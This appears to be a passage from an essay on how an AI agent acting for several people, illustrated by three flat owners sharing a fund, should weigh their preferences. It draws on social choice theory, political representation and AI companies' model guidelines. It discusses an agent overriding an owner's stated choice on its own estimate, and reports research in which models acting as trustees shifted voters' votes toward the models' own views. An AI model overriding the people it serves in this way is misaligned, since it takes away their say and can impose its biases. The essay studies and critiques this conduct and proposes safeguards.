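If Ben's and Chloe's units are equal and the agent knows only that *k* is between 3 and 5, it should build the terrace. If *k* is between 1 and 6, whether the terrace or the lift ranks higher depends on the value of *k*, but both rank above the bank at every value in that range. The agent can therefore rule out the bank and let the owners choose between the other two.

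Pivato (2010), in *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, builds this partial ranking by giving each person an equal chance of being anyone, as Harsanyi did, but allowing the ranking of possible lives to be incomplete. He proves that any other ranking of policies that follows unanimous improvements, treats people alike and obeys the main axiom of expected utility theory must keep all the partial ranking's comparisons and can only add new ones.

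Pivato also responds to Sen's complaint that lottery utilities mix how much people want things with how they feel about risk. He imagines that Juan, who loves gambling, and Sue, whom it makes anxious, each appoint a delegate who wants the same things they do but is neutral about risk. The agent would add up the delegates' lottery utilities. This works only if there is a fact about how much Juan wants something that is separate from his choices between gambles, and Greaves doubts that there is.

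It is harder to decide how wide the range should be. If *W* has to include every informed owner's weights, Ana's 6 and the others' 1 are enough to prevent a choice between the two projects. A single extreme view can prevent a ranking, just as a single dissenter can under the Strong Pareto Rule. If the agent leaves out extreme views, it has to decide which ones are extreme.

### Bargaining without comparisons

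The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that needs no comparisons between people at all. It starts from what each person would get if they failed to agree, $d_i$, and chooses the option that maximises the product of their gains:

$$\prod_i \big(u_i(x) - d_i\big)$$

Multiplying Ana's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the same option wins. Adding a constant to her utilities changes nothing, because $d_i$ shifts by the same amount. If the money stays in the bank when the owners disagree, the terrace scores 1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and the lift scores 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.4. The bar proposal makes no difference, because Ben and Chloe would rather have no agreement than a bar.

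Nash's rule also allows lotteries. For the owners, the best lottery under the rule gives the terrace about a 3% chance and the lift 97%. This lottery also maximises the weighted sum of their utilities when each person's weight is 1 divided by that person's gain under the lottery. Ana has the largest weight because she gains the least. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* therefore classes Nash's rule as a "collective" normalisation, in which each person's scale depends on everyone's utilities.

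The main objection to the rule is that it favors people who have good alternatives to an agreement. Suppose that if the talks fail, Ana can rent a garden nearby that she likes as much as the lift, so that $d_i$ is 0.4 for her and still 0 for the others. The lift then gives her no gain, and its product falls to 0. The terrace wins if the agent must choose a single project, and if lotteries are allowed, its chance rises from about 3% to about 47%. Yet Ana wants the terrace no more than before and needs it less. Rawls objected to bargaining solutions as a basis for justice because they distribute benefits according to people's power to make threats.

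Nash's product does not measure who gains more, so if Ana asked why Ben's preference won out over hers, the agent could not say that Ben had more at stake. The product might still be a good prediction of what the owners would agree to, or an acceptable way to settle their dispute if they all started from fair positions.

### Agents with several principals

AI researchers have adopted several of these methods. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell studied a machine that acts over time for several principals, meaning the people on whose behalf it acts. They asked which policies are Pareto optimal, so that no other policy would be better for one principal and at least as good for the rest, each judging by her own beliefs. If the principals have the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If their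 beliefs differ, the weights have to change as the machine makes observations. After observations *h*, it maximises

$$\sum_i w_i \, P_i(h) \, E_i[u_i \mid h]$$

where $w_i$ is principal *i*'s initial weight, $P_i(h)$ is the probability that she gave to those observations in advance, and $E_i[u_i \mid h]$ is the utility that she now expects. People whose predictions come true gain influence.

For example, Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that the city will raise property tax this year, while Ben and Chloe put it at 20%. The rise would not affect how much anyone wants either project. With equal initial weights, the agent's policy is to build the terrace if the tax goes up, because the weights are then 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 and *k* is 4. If the tax stays the same, *k* is ¼ and the agent builds the lift. The owners all prefer this policy to tossing a coin:

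| Expected utility | Coin toss | Decide by the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Chloe | 0.70 | 0.88 |

They are, in effect, betting their influence over the fund on an unrelated tax decision. Like the two duellists, they agree only because they disagree about the facts. If the true chance of a rise is 50%, the policy is no better for anyone than the coin toss. Critch and Russell's result is useful for principals who would otherwise refuse to share a machine, since each can expect to do well by her own judgment. But it doesn't set the initial weights, so the principals would have to negotiate them.

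In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues studied a robot that learns people's payoffs by watching what they choose and then maximises the sum. People can mislead the robot by choosing things they do not really want, but doing so lowers their own payoffs, which gives them some reason to be honest. Adding up the payoffs still assumes that they can be measured in a common unit.

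Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman used variance normalisation in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), where an agent has to weigh competing ethical theories. Huiying Zhong and colleagues, in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), learn a separate reward function for each party and consider several ways to combine them, including the utilitarian sum and Nash's product. For the building fund, leaving the money in the bank is a natural starting point for Nash's product. A chatbot that answers questions for millions of people has no obvious starting point. Which response wins can depend on whether its developers measure each person's gain from a refusal, an older model's answer or the worst possible answer.

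## When a representative may set aside what people said

Being right that an informed Chloe would want the lift does not by itself permit the agent to build it while she is still asking for a terrace. Political theorists know this problem well because elected representatives face it whenever they think their voters are mistaken.

### Delegates and trustees

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes delegates, who follow the expressed preferences of the people they represent, from trustees, who follow their own understanding of what is best. James Madison described representative government as delegation to a few elected citizens, and warned that enlightened statesmen would not always be in office. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgment for their opinion would betray them.

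The political theorist Hanna Pitkin thought that each conception captures something a representative must do. She imagines standing in for Jones, who is bad with numbers, at a financial conference. If she did what Jones would do, she would give up in despair and probably decide wrongly, which is not what anyone sends a representative to do. A digital twin that repeats Chloe's mistake about the terrace fails her in the same way. But voters must also be able to hold a representative to account by their own preferences. Pitkin recommends judging representatives by the reasons they give for disobeying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she never adequately explains how to identify what is objectively in people's interest.

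The agent could follow Chloe's word and build the terrace. It could act on its estimate and build the lift, or it could tell her about her bedroom and ask again. In the imaginary survey of flat owners, 70% of the top-floor owners who had seen a building plan preferred the lift, so suppose the agent gives Chloe a 70% chance of switching. If she would not switch, her utilities stay as she stated them. The owners' summed utilities are then:

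| | If she would switch (70%) | If she would not (30%) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow her word | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.78 |
| Act on the estimate | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.25 |
| Tell her and ask again | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.34 |

Asking does best, but only by 0.09 over acting on the estimate. If the owners lost more than 0.09 because the conversation delayed the work, an agent that cared only about the sum would skip the conversation. Anyone who thinks the agent should ask Chloe anyway needs a reason other than accuracy.

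### Taking people at their word

People often want things without having thought about them, and may want something else tomorrow. In *Taking Unconsidered Preferences Seriously* (2006), the economist Robert Sugden argues that it is still good for them to be able to get those things. He values opportunity, meaning the range of things a person could have if she chose them. She can value a wide range without knowing what she will pick from it or having a consistent ranking of the options. If Ana buys a garden chair on a whim with her own money, the agent should not ask whether she would still want it after thinking it over.

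Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) attack the search for error-free preferences more directly in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Suppose someone chooses cake when the cake is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is. Many behavioural economists would treat this as a sign of error and try to find what he would prefer without it. Infante and colleagues question whether there is an error, since someone who reasoned perfectly, and knew everything about cake and his own health, might still feel more tempted by whatever he saw first. To "purify" his preferences, an economist has to assume that there is a rational agent with consistent preferences inside him, and Infante and colleagues find no psychological basis for that assumption.

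This is a bigger problem for the agent's numbers than for its plan to correct Chloe. She is wrong about where the terrace would go and would see that as soon as someone pointed it out, so Sugden can have no objection to telling her. But the agent also assigns an informed Chloe a utility of exactly 0.4 for the terrace, and it can't get that number from one fact about her bedroom. As with the cake, how much she likes the terrace may depend on what she sees first.

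### Looking behind what people say

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler also use a cafeteria, in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003). The manager has to put the food somewhere, and the arrangement affects what customers take, so she influences them whatever she does. Sunstein and Thaler think she should pick the arrangement that leaves customers best off by their own standards, while keeping every dish available. This is paternalist because she steers people, and libertarian because they can still choose any dish. Sunstein and Thaler consider a decision bad if the person would change it given complete information, unlimited mental ability and full self-control, which is close to Harsanyi's test.

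The agent is in the manager's position whenever it lists the projects or sets a default for owners who don't reply. Sugden could accept that the agent can't avoid influencing the owners, but still deny that it should steer them toward what it believes is good for them. It could list the projects in random order instead. Sunstein and Thaler would ask why it should do that if it knows that one order leads to more regret than another.

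The libertarian half of the proposal, which leaves people free to opt out, does not carry over easily to the building fund, whoever is right about cafeterias. Once a terrace is built above her bedroom, Chloe cannot opt out of it the way a customer can reach past the fruit at the front.

People may also say they want little because their circumstances have taught them not to hope for more. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. Amartya Sen cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. He did not conclude that the widows were healthier. Martha Nussbaum writes about Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less than the men earned and accepted this as the way things were. Information may not change such preferences, since a woman can know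 exactly what the men earn and still not ask for the same.

The owners' decision could depend on a preference like this. Once Chloe is informed, she and Ana together give each project 1.4, so Ben's scores determine the result. If years of staying indoors had led him to say he no longer minded, and he gave the terrace 1 and the lift 0.9, the terrace would win by 2.4 to 2.3.

Sen and Nussbaum would look at what Ben can do, such as leave the building when he likes, as well as what he says he wants. But people also adapt in ways that nobody needs to correct. Someone who can no longer walk far may come to love things he used to ignore, and treating his contentment as damage would be insulting. An agent that overruled him would also need a list of what matters in a life, which Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy excludes. Nussbaum reduces the danger by asking governments to make people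 able to do certain things while leaving them free not to. The agent could do something similar for Ben by making him a real offer of a lift, with a price and a completion date, before accepting that he doesn't want one.

### What changes when other people bear the cost

If the agent builds the lift despite what Chloe said, Ana loses a terrace that would have won on the owners' stated preferences. She can fairly ask why she should lose it because the agent corrected somebody else's vote. If Chloe really would have switched, the agent can answer that the terrace was ahead only because of a mistake. If the agent's estimate is wrong, both Ana and Chloe lose what they wanted.

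The other owners also affect how sure the agent needs to be. Let *p* be the chance that Chloe would switch. The lift is then worth 0.6 more to her than the terrace with probability *p*, and 0.5 less otherwise. Judged by her good alone, the agent should build it if

$$0.6p - 0.5(1 - p) > 0$$

which means that *p* is above about 45%. But Ben gains 0.8 from the lift and Ana loses 0.6, so an agent that maximises the sum would build it if

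$$0.2 + 0.6p - 0.5(1 - p) > 0$$

or whenever *p* is above about 27%. It would therefore overrule Chloe even if it thought that she would probably stand by her word. It might describe this as correcting her mistake, when Ben's gain had tipped the balance.

Andrew Rehfeld's *Representation Rethought* helps describe what has gone wrong by separating three questions that "delegate or trustee" combines: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgment she relies on, and how far she responds to the people she represents. Each question has two possible answers, so there are eight types of representative instead of two. An agent that relies on its own judgment might aim only at Chloe's good or at the good of the whole building. Chloe has more reason to accept the first aim if the agent is filling in her row of the table. The agent can keep the two aims separate by applying the 45% test to her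 row before adding anything up.

Filling in that row also gives the agent power. Ana and Ben disagree, so under majority rule the agent's estimate of Chloe's preference decides the outcome. Ben could get his lift without misreporting his own preferences, by telling the agent that Chloe is a light sleeper. She could not dispute the claim unless the agent showed it to her.

An agent that estimates everyone's preferences can also make the same mistake about all of them. Suppose all three owners would want the terrace if informed, but for each owner the agent has a 20% chance of wrongly estimating a preference for the lift. If the errors are independent, the majority of the estimates will be wrong about 10% of the time. If the errors come from one shared bias, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, and each time the agent will report unanimous support for the lift.

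Language models do show biases of this sort. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had GPT-4o write a hundred biographies of imaginary American voters, then asked four models how each voter would vote on various policies. As delegates, the models predicted the vote. As trustees, they estimated how good a "yes" or a "no" would be for the voter over different periods, and the researchers combined these figures with varying weights on the long term. One method used six five-year periods:

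$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t u_t$$

With $\alpha$ near 1, effects 30 years away count almost as much as immediate ones.

On policies that divide experts, models acting as trustees moved towards their own defaults, the positions they took when they had no voter to represent. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default for 57% of voters when it acted as a delegate and 72% when it acted as a trustee with a long view. For GPT-4o, the figures were 63% and 83%. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The change was very uneven across parties. Votes cast for Republicans agreed with the models' defaults 19% of the time under delegation and almost 62% under trusteeship, while agreement for Democrats fell from 92% to 86%. Votes cast for people on low incomes also changed more than those cast for people on high incomes.

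Trusteeship looked better on five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. Support for restricting emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' defaults matched the expert view on these topics, so a model that replaced the voter's opinion with its own would have produced the same improvement. The voters were also invented, as Fulay and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody could check whether any vote served their interests. The models date from around 2024 and newer ones may behave differently, though in this experiment the larger models generally showed a wider gap between the two roles than the smaller ones.

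### What an AI system should go by

The philosopher Iason Gabriel drew up a list of things with which developers might align an AI system in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). Applied to Chloe, it looks like this:

| Target | The agent does | For Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | It backs the terrace. |
| Expressed intentions | what she means | It backs a terrace that she can actually use, with a door and a railing. |
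| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | It may back the lift, if she once moved house to escape noise. |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if rational and informed | It backs the lift. |
| Interests | what is best for her | It protects her sleep, even if an informed Chloe would not. |
| Values | what is morally right, by her standards or society's | It also considers what the owners owe Ben. |

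Gabriel finds faults in the earlier entries. Few researchers want an agent to follow instructions completely literally. An agent may need a good understanding of someone's preferences and values to grasp what she intends, and her intentions can be faulty or fail to cover unforeseen situations. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough either, because they can be misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Informed preferences avoid some of these faults, but *Position* (2024), which restates part of the list, points out that researchers would have to apply a corrective filter to the preferences they observe. Whoever designs the filter gains the power that Chloe had reason to worry about.

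Gabriel himself favours values. Because people disagree about values, *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) concludes that people must agree on principles for AI, or some will impose their views on the rest. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes treating values as the criteria people use when choosing, except those that are only means to something else. A developer could then at least ask Chloe which criteria she used.

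Baum doubts that collective agreement gives an AI system a neutral starting point. He thinks society has no single overall view for a machine to discover, so designers must first settle standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Designers can't leave these choices to the AI, because it would need them settled before it could consult anyone. In the building, they would have to decide whether tenants count as well as owners, and whether the agent should use Chloe's stated row or her informed one. Either choice could change the winner. Baum adds that designers who reject social choice face similar questions, such as whether to count future generations.

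Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather replace preferences as the target of alignment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values and that rationality consists in maximising their satisfaction. It draws on arguments that a rational agent need not obey expected utility theory, and adds that the theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. They propose aligning each system with standards suited to its social role, and having everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. An AI assistant and an AI building manager would then have different standards, as people in those jobs do.

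*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains that this also changes how to read the comparisons developers collect for training. An annotator who picks one answer over another is mostly judging whether it is a good answer of its kind, and the choice is little evidence of what the eventual user wants. The same paper observes that training fixes these judgments as they were when collected, while users and the world keep changing. Negotiated standards would need regular renegotiation for the same reason.

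A negotiated role has real attractions for the owners. They could agree that the agent must tell everyone which flats a project would affect, and that it must never guess an owner's vote while she can still answer. Neither rule requires a value for *k*. But the agent would still have to choose between the terrace and the lift. If the owners told it to follow the majority, they would still be using an aggregation rule, though one they had agreed on. The negotiation itself can favour whoever can most easily walk away, like Ana with her rented garden. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites work on systems with several principals showing that no single objective can satisfy all the stakeholders at once. The proposal does give a losing owner a procedure that she accepted before she knew who would lose.

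### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published with the edition of 29 October 2026, says that models must understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. But the new edition also sets firm limits on guessing. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, OpenAI considers it paternalism when a model secretly decides what a user really wants, and tells its models not to mistake a prediction for a decision.

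One of its examples is a small version of Chloe's case. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate dessert. The model should check with him once, and place the order if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should not ask. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi reads the edition as telling the model to check whenever it thinks someone might not endorse a request on reflection. So the model uses its estimate of the user's informed preference to decide whether to ask, and then follows his answer.

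OpenAI is stricter about agents that act on their own. An agent booking a business trip with limits of $4,000 and 24 hours must stay within both, even if exceeding them would serve the traveller's interests. OpenAI's general reason, given in March 2026, is that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command instead, partly because it values people's autonomy and intellectual freedom.

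*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, gives Claude more of a trustee's concerns. Claude should interpret a user's immediate desires "neither too literally nor too liberally" and also attend to the user's final goals, unstated standards and long-term flourishing. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs without necessarily fixing them. If the programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is unwise, Claude should say so and then try to do it that way. Anthropic warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but also considers needless questions during simple tasks a fault.

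Both companies would probably want their models to tell Chloe about her bedroom and then accept her answer. The documents are less helpful on what to do about Ana and Ben. OpenAI places itself above developers and developers above users. Anthropic generally sides with the business that deploys Claude when its goals conflict with a user's, unless that would mean harming or deceiving the user or keeping her from urgent help. These rankings go by role, and all three owners have the same role. Anthropic also protects a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". The agent respected that right when it left the ranking of Ana's lives to Ana. The right also lets Chloe judge how good a terrace would be for her, but it doesn't extend to how to spend a fund that belongs to three people.

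Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI concedes that its current models do not fully reflect the new edition.

### Comparing safeguards

Disclosure is the easiest protection to provide. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the Model Spec in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them. The agent could likewise show Chloe the row it has filled in for her. Fulay and colleagues similarly say that a system acting as a trustee should tell its users explicitly that it is doing so.

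When an agent serves several people, explaining a decision to one of them can reveal private information about another. Ana is entitled to know why she lost her terrace, but the reason may be Ben's medical condition. OpenAI's models are supposed to keep such information private. For example, if a user who has confided that she is pregnant asks for help moving a lunch with colleagues to another restaurant, the message should mention only dietary restrictions. The agent could tell Ana that an owner has a serious need for the lift. That would protect Ben, but Ana couldn't check the claim. An outsider they both trusted could examine the evidence for her.

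Confirmation gives Chloe more control, because nothing happens until she answers. It takes time, and an agent that asked again after every answer it disliked would wear her down. The rule in the sweets example, to ask once and then obey, prevents that. Confirmation is no use if she is unconscious or can't be found.

An appeal can help in those cases if the decision can still be reversed when she returns. For example, the agent could reserve a builder but wait two weeks before signing the contract. It also matters who hears the appeal, because an agent that reviews its own estimate will probably repeat its mistake. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that, from 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy requires qualified human oversight and disclosure to the people affected when its customers use Claude for decisions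 about health, finances or legal rights. A human overseer could hear Chloe's appeal, though the policy does not guarantee her an appeal.

The owners could also let the agent depart from a statement only to correct a factual error, and require it to name the fact. It could cite the terrace's position above Chloe's bedroom, which she can check against the plans, but not a belief that she would care more about quiet if she were wiser. This rule would have blocked much of the drift that Fulay and colleagues found, because a model's opinion about immigration is not a fact that the voter has missed. It also fits Pitkin's demand for reasons. However, the agent must accept an adaptive preference as stated, so if Ben says he has stopped caring about going out, it can offer him the lift but not insist on it. The agent could also still steer Chloe by choosing which facts to mention, as it could with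 the photographs and the recording.

These safeguards serve different purposes, so the owners can combine them. Suppose that Chloe is on a long flight and the builder's offer expires tonight. The agent can't ask her, and whichever project it chooses, it will be guessing about somebody. The owners could have agreed beforehand, for example, that the agent may depart from what an absent owner said only if it can name a fact she had not seen, it thinks the change would be better for her on her own scale, and the contract lets her cancel within two weeks. If the builder refuses the cancellation term, the agent should follow what she said.
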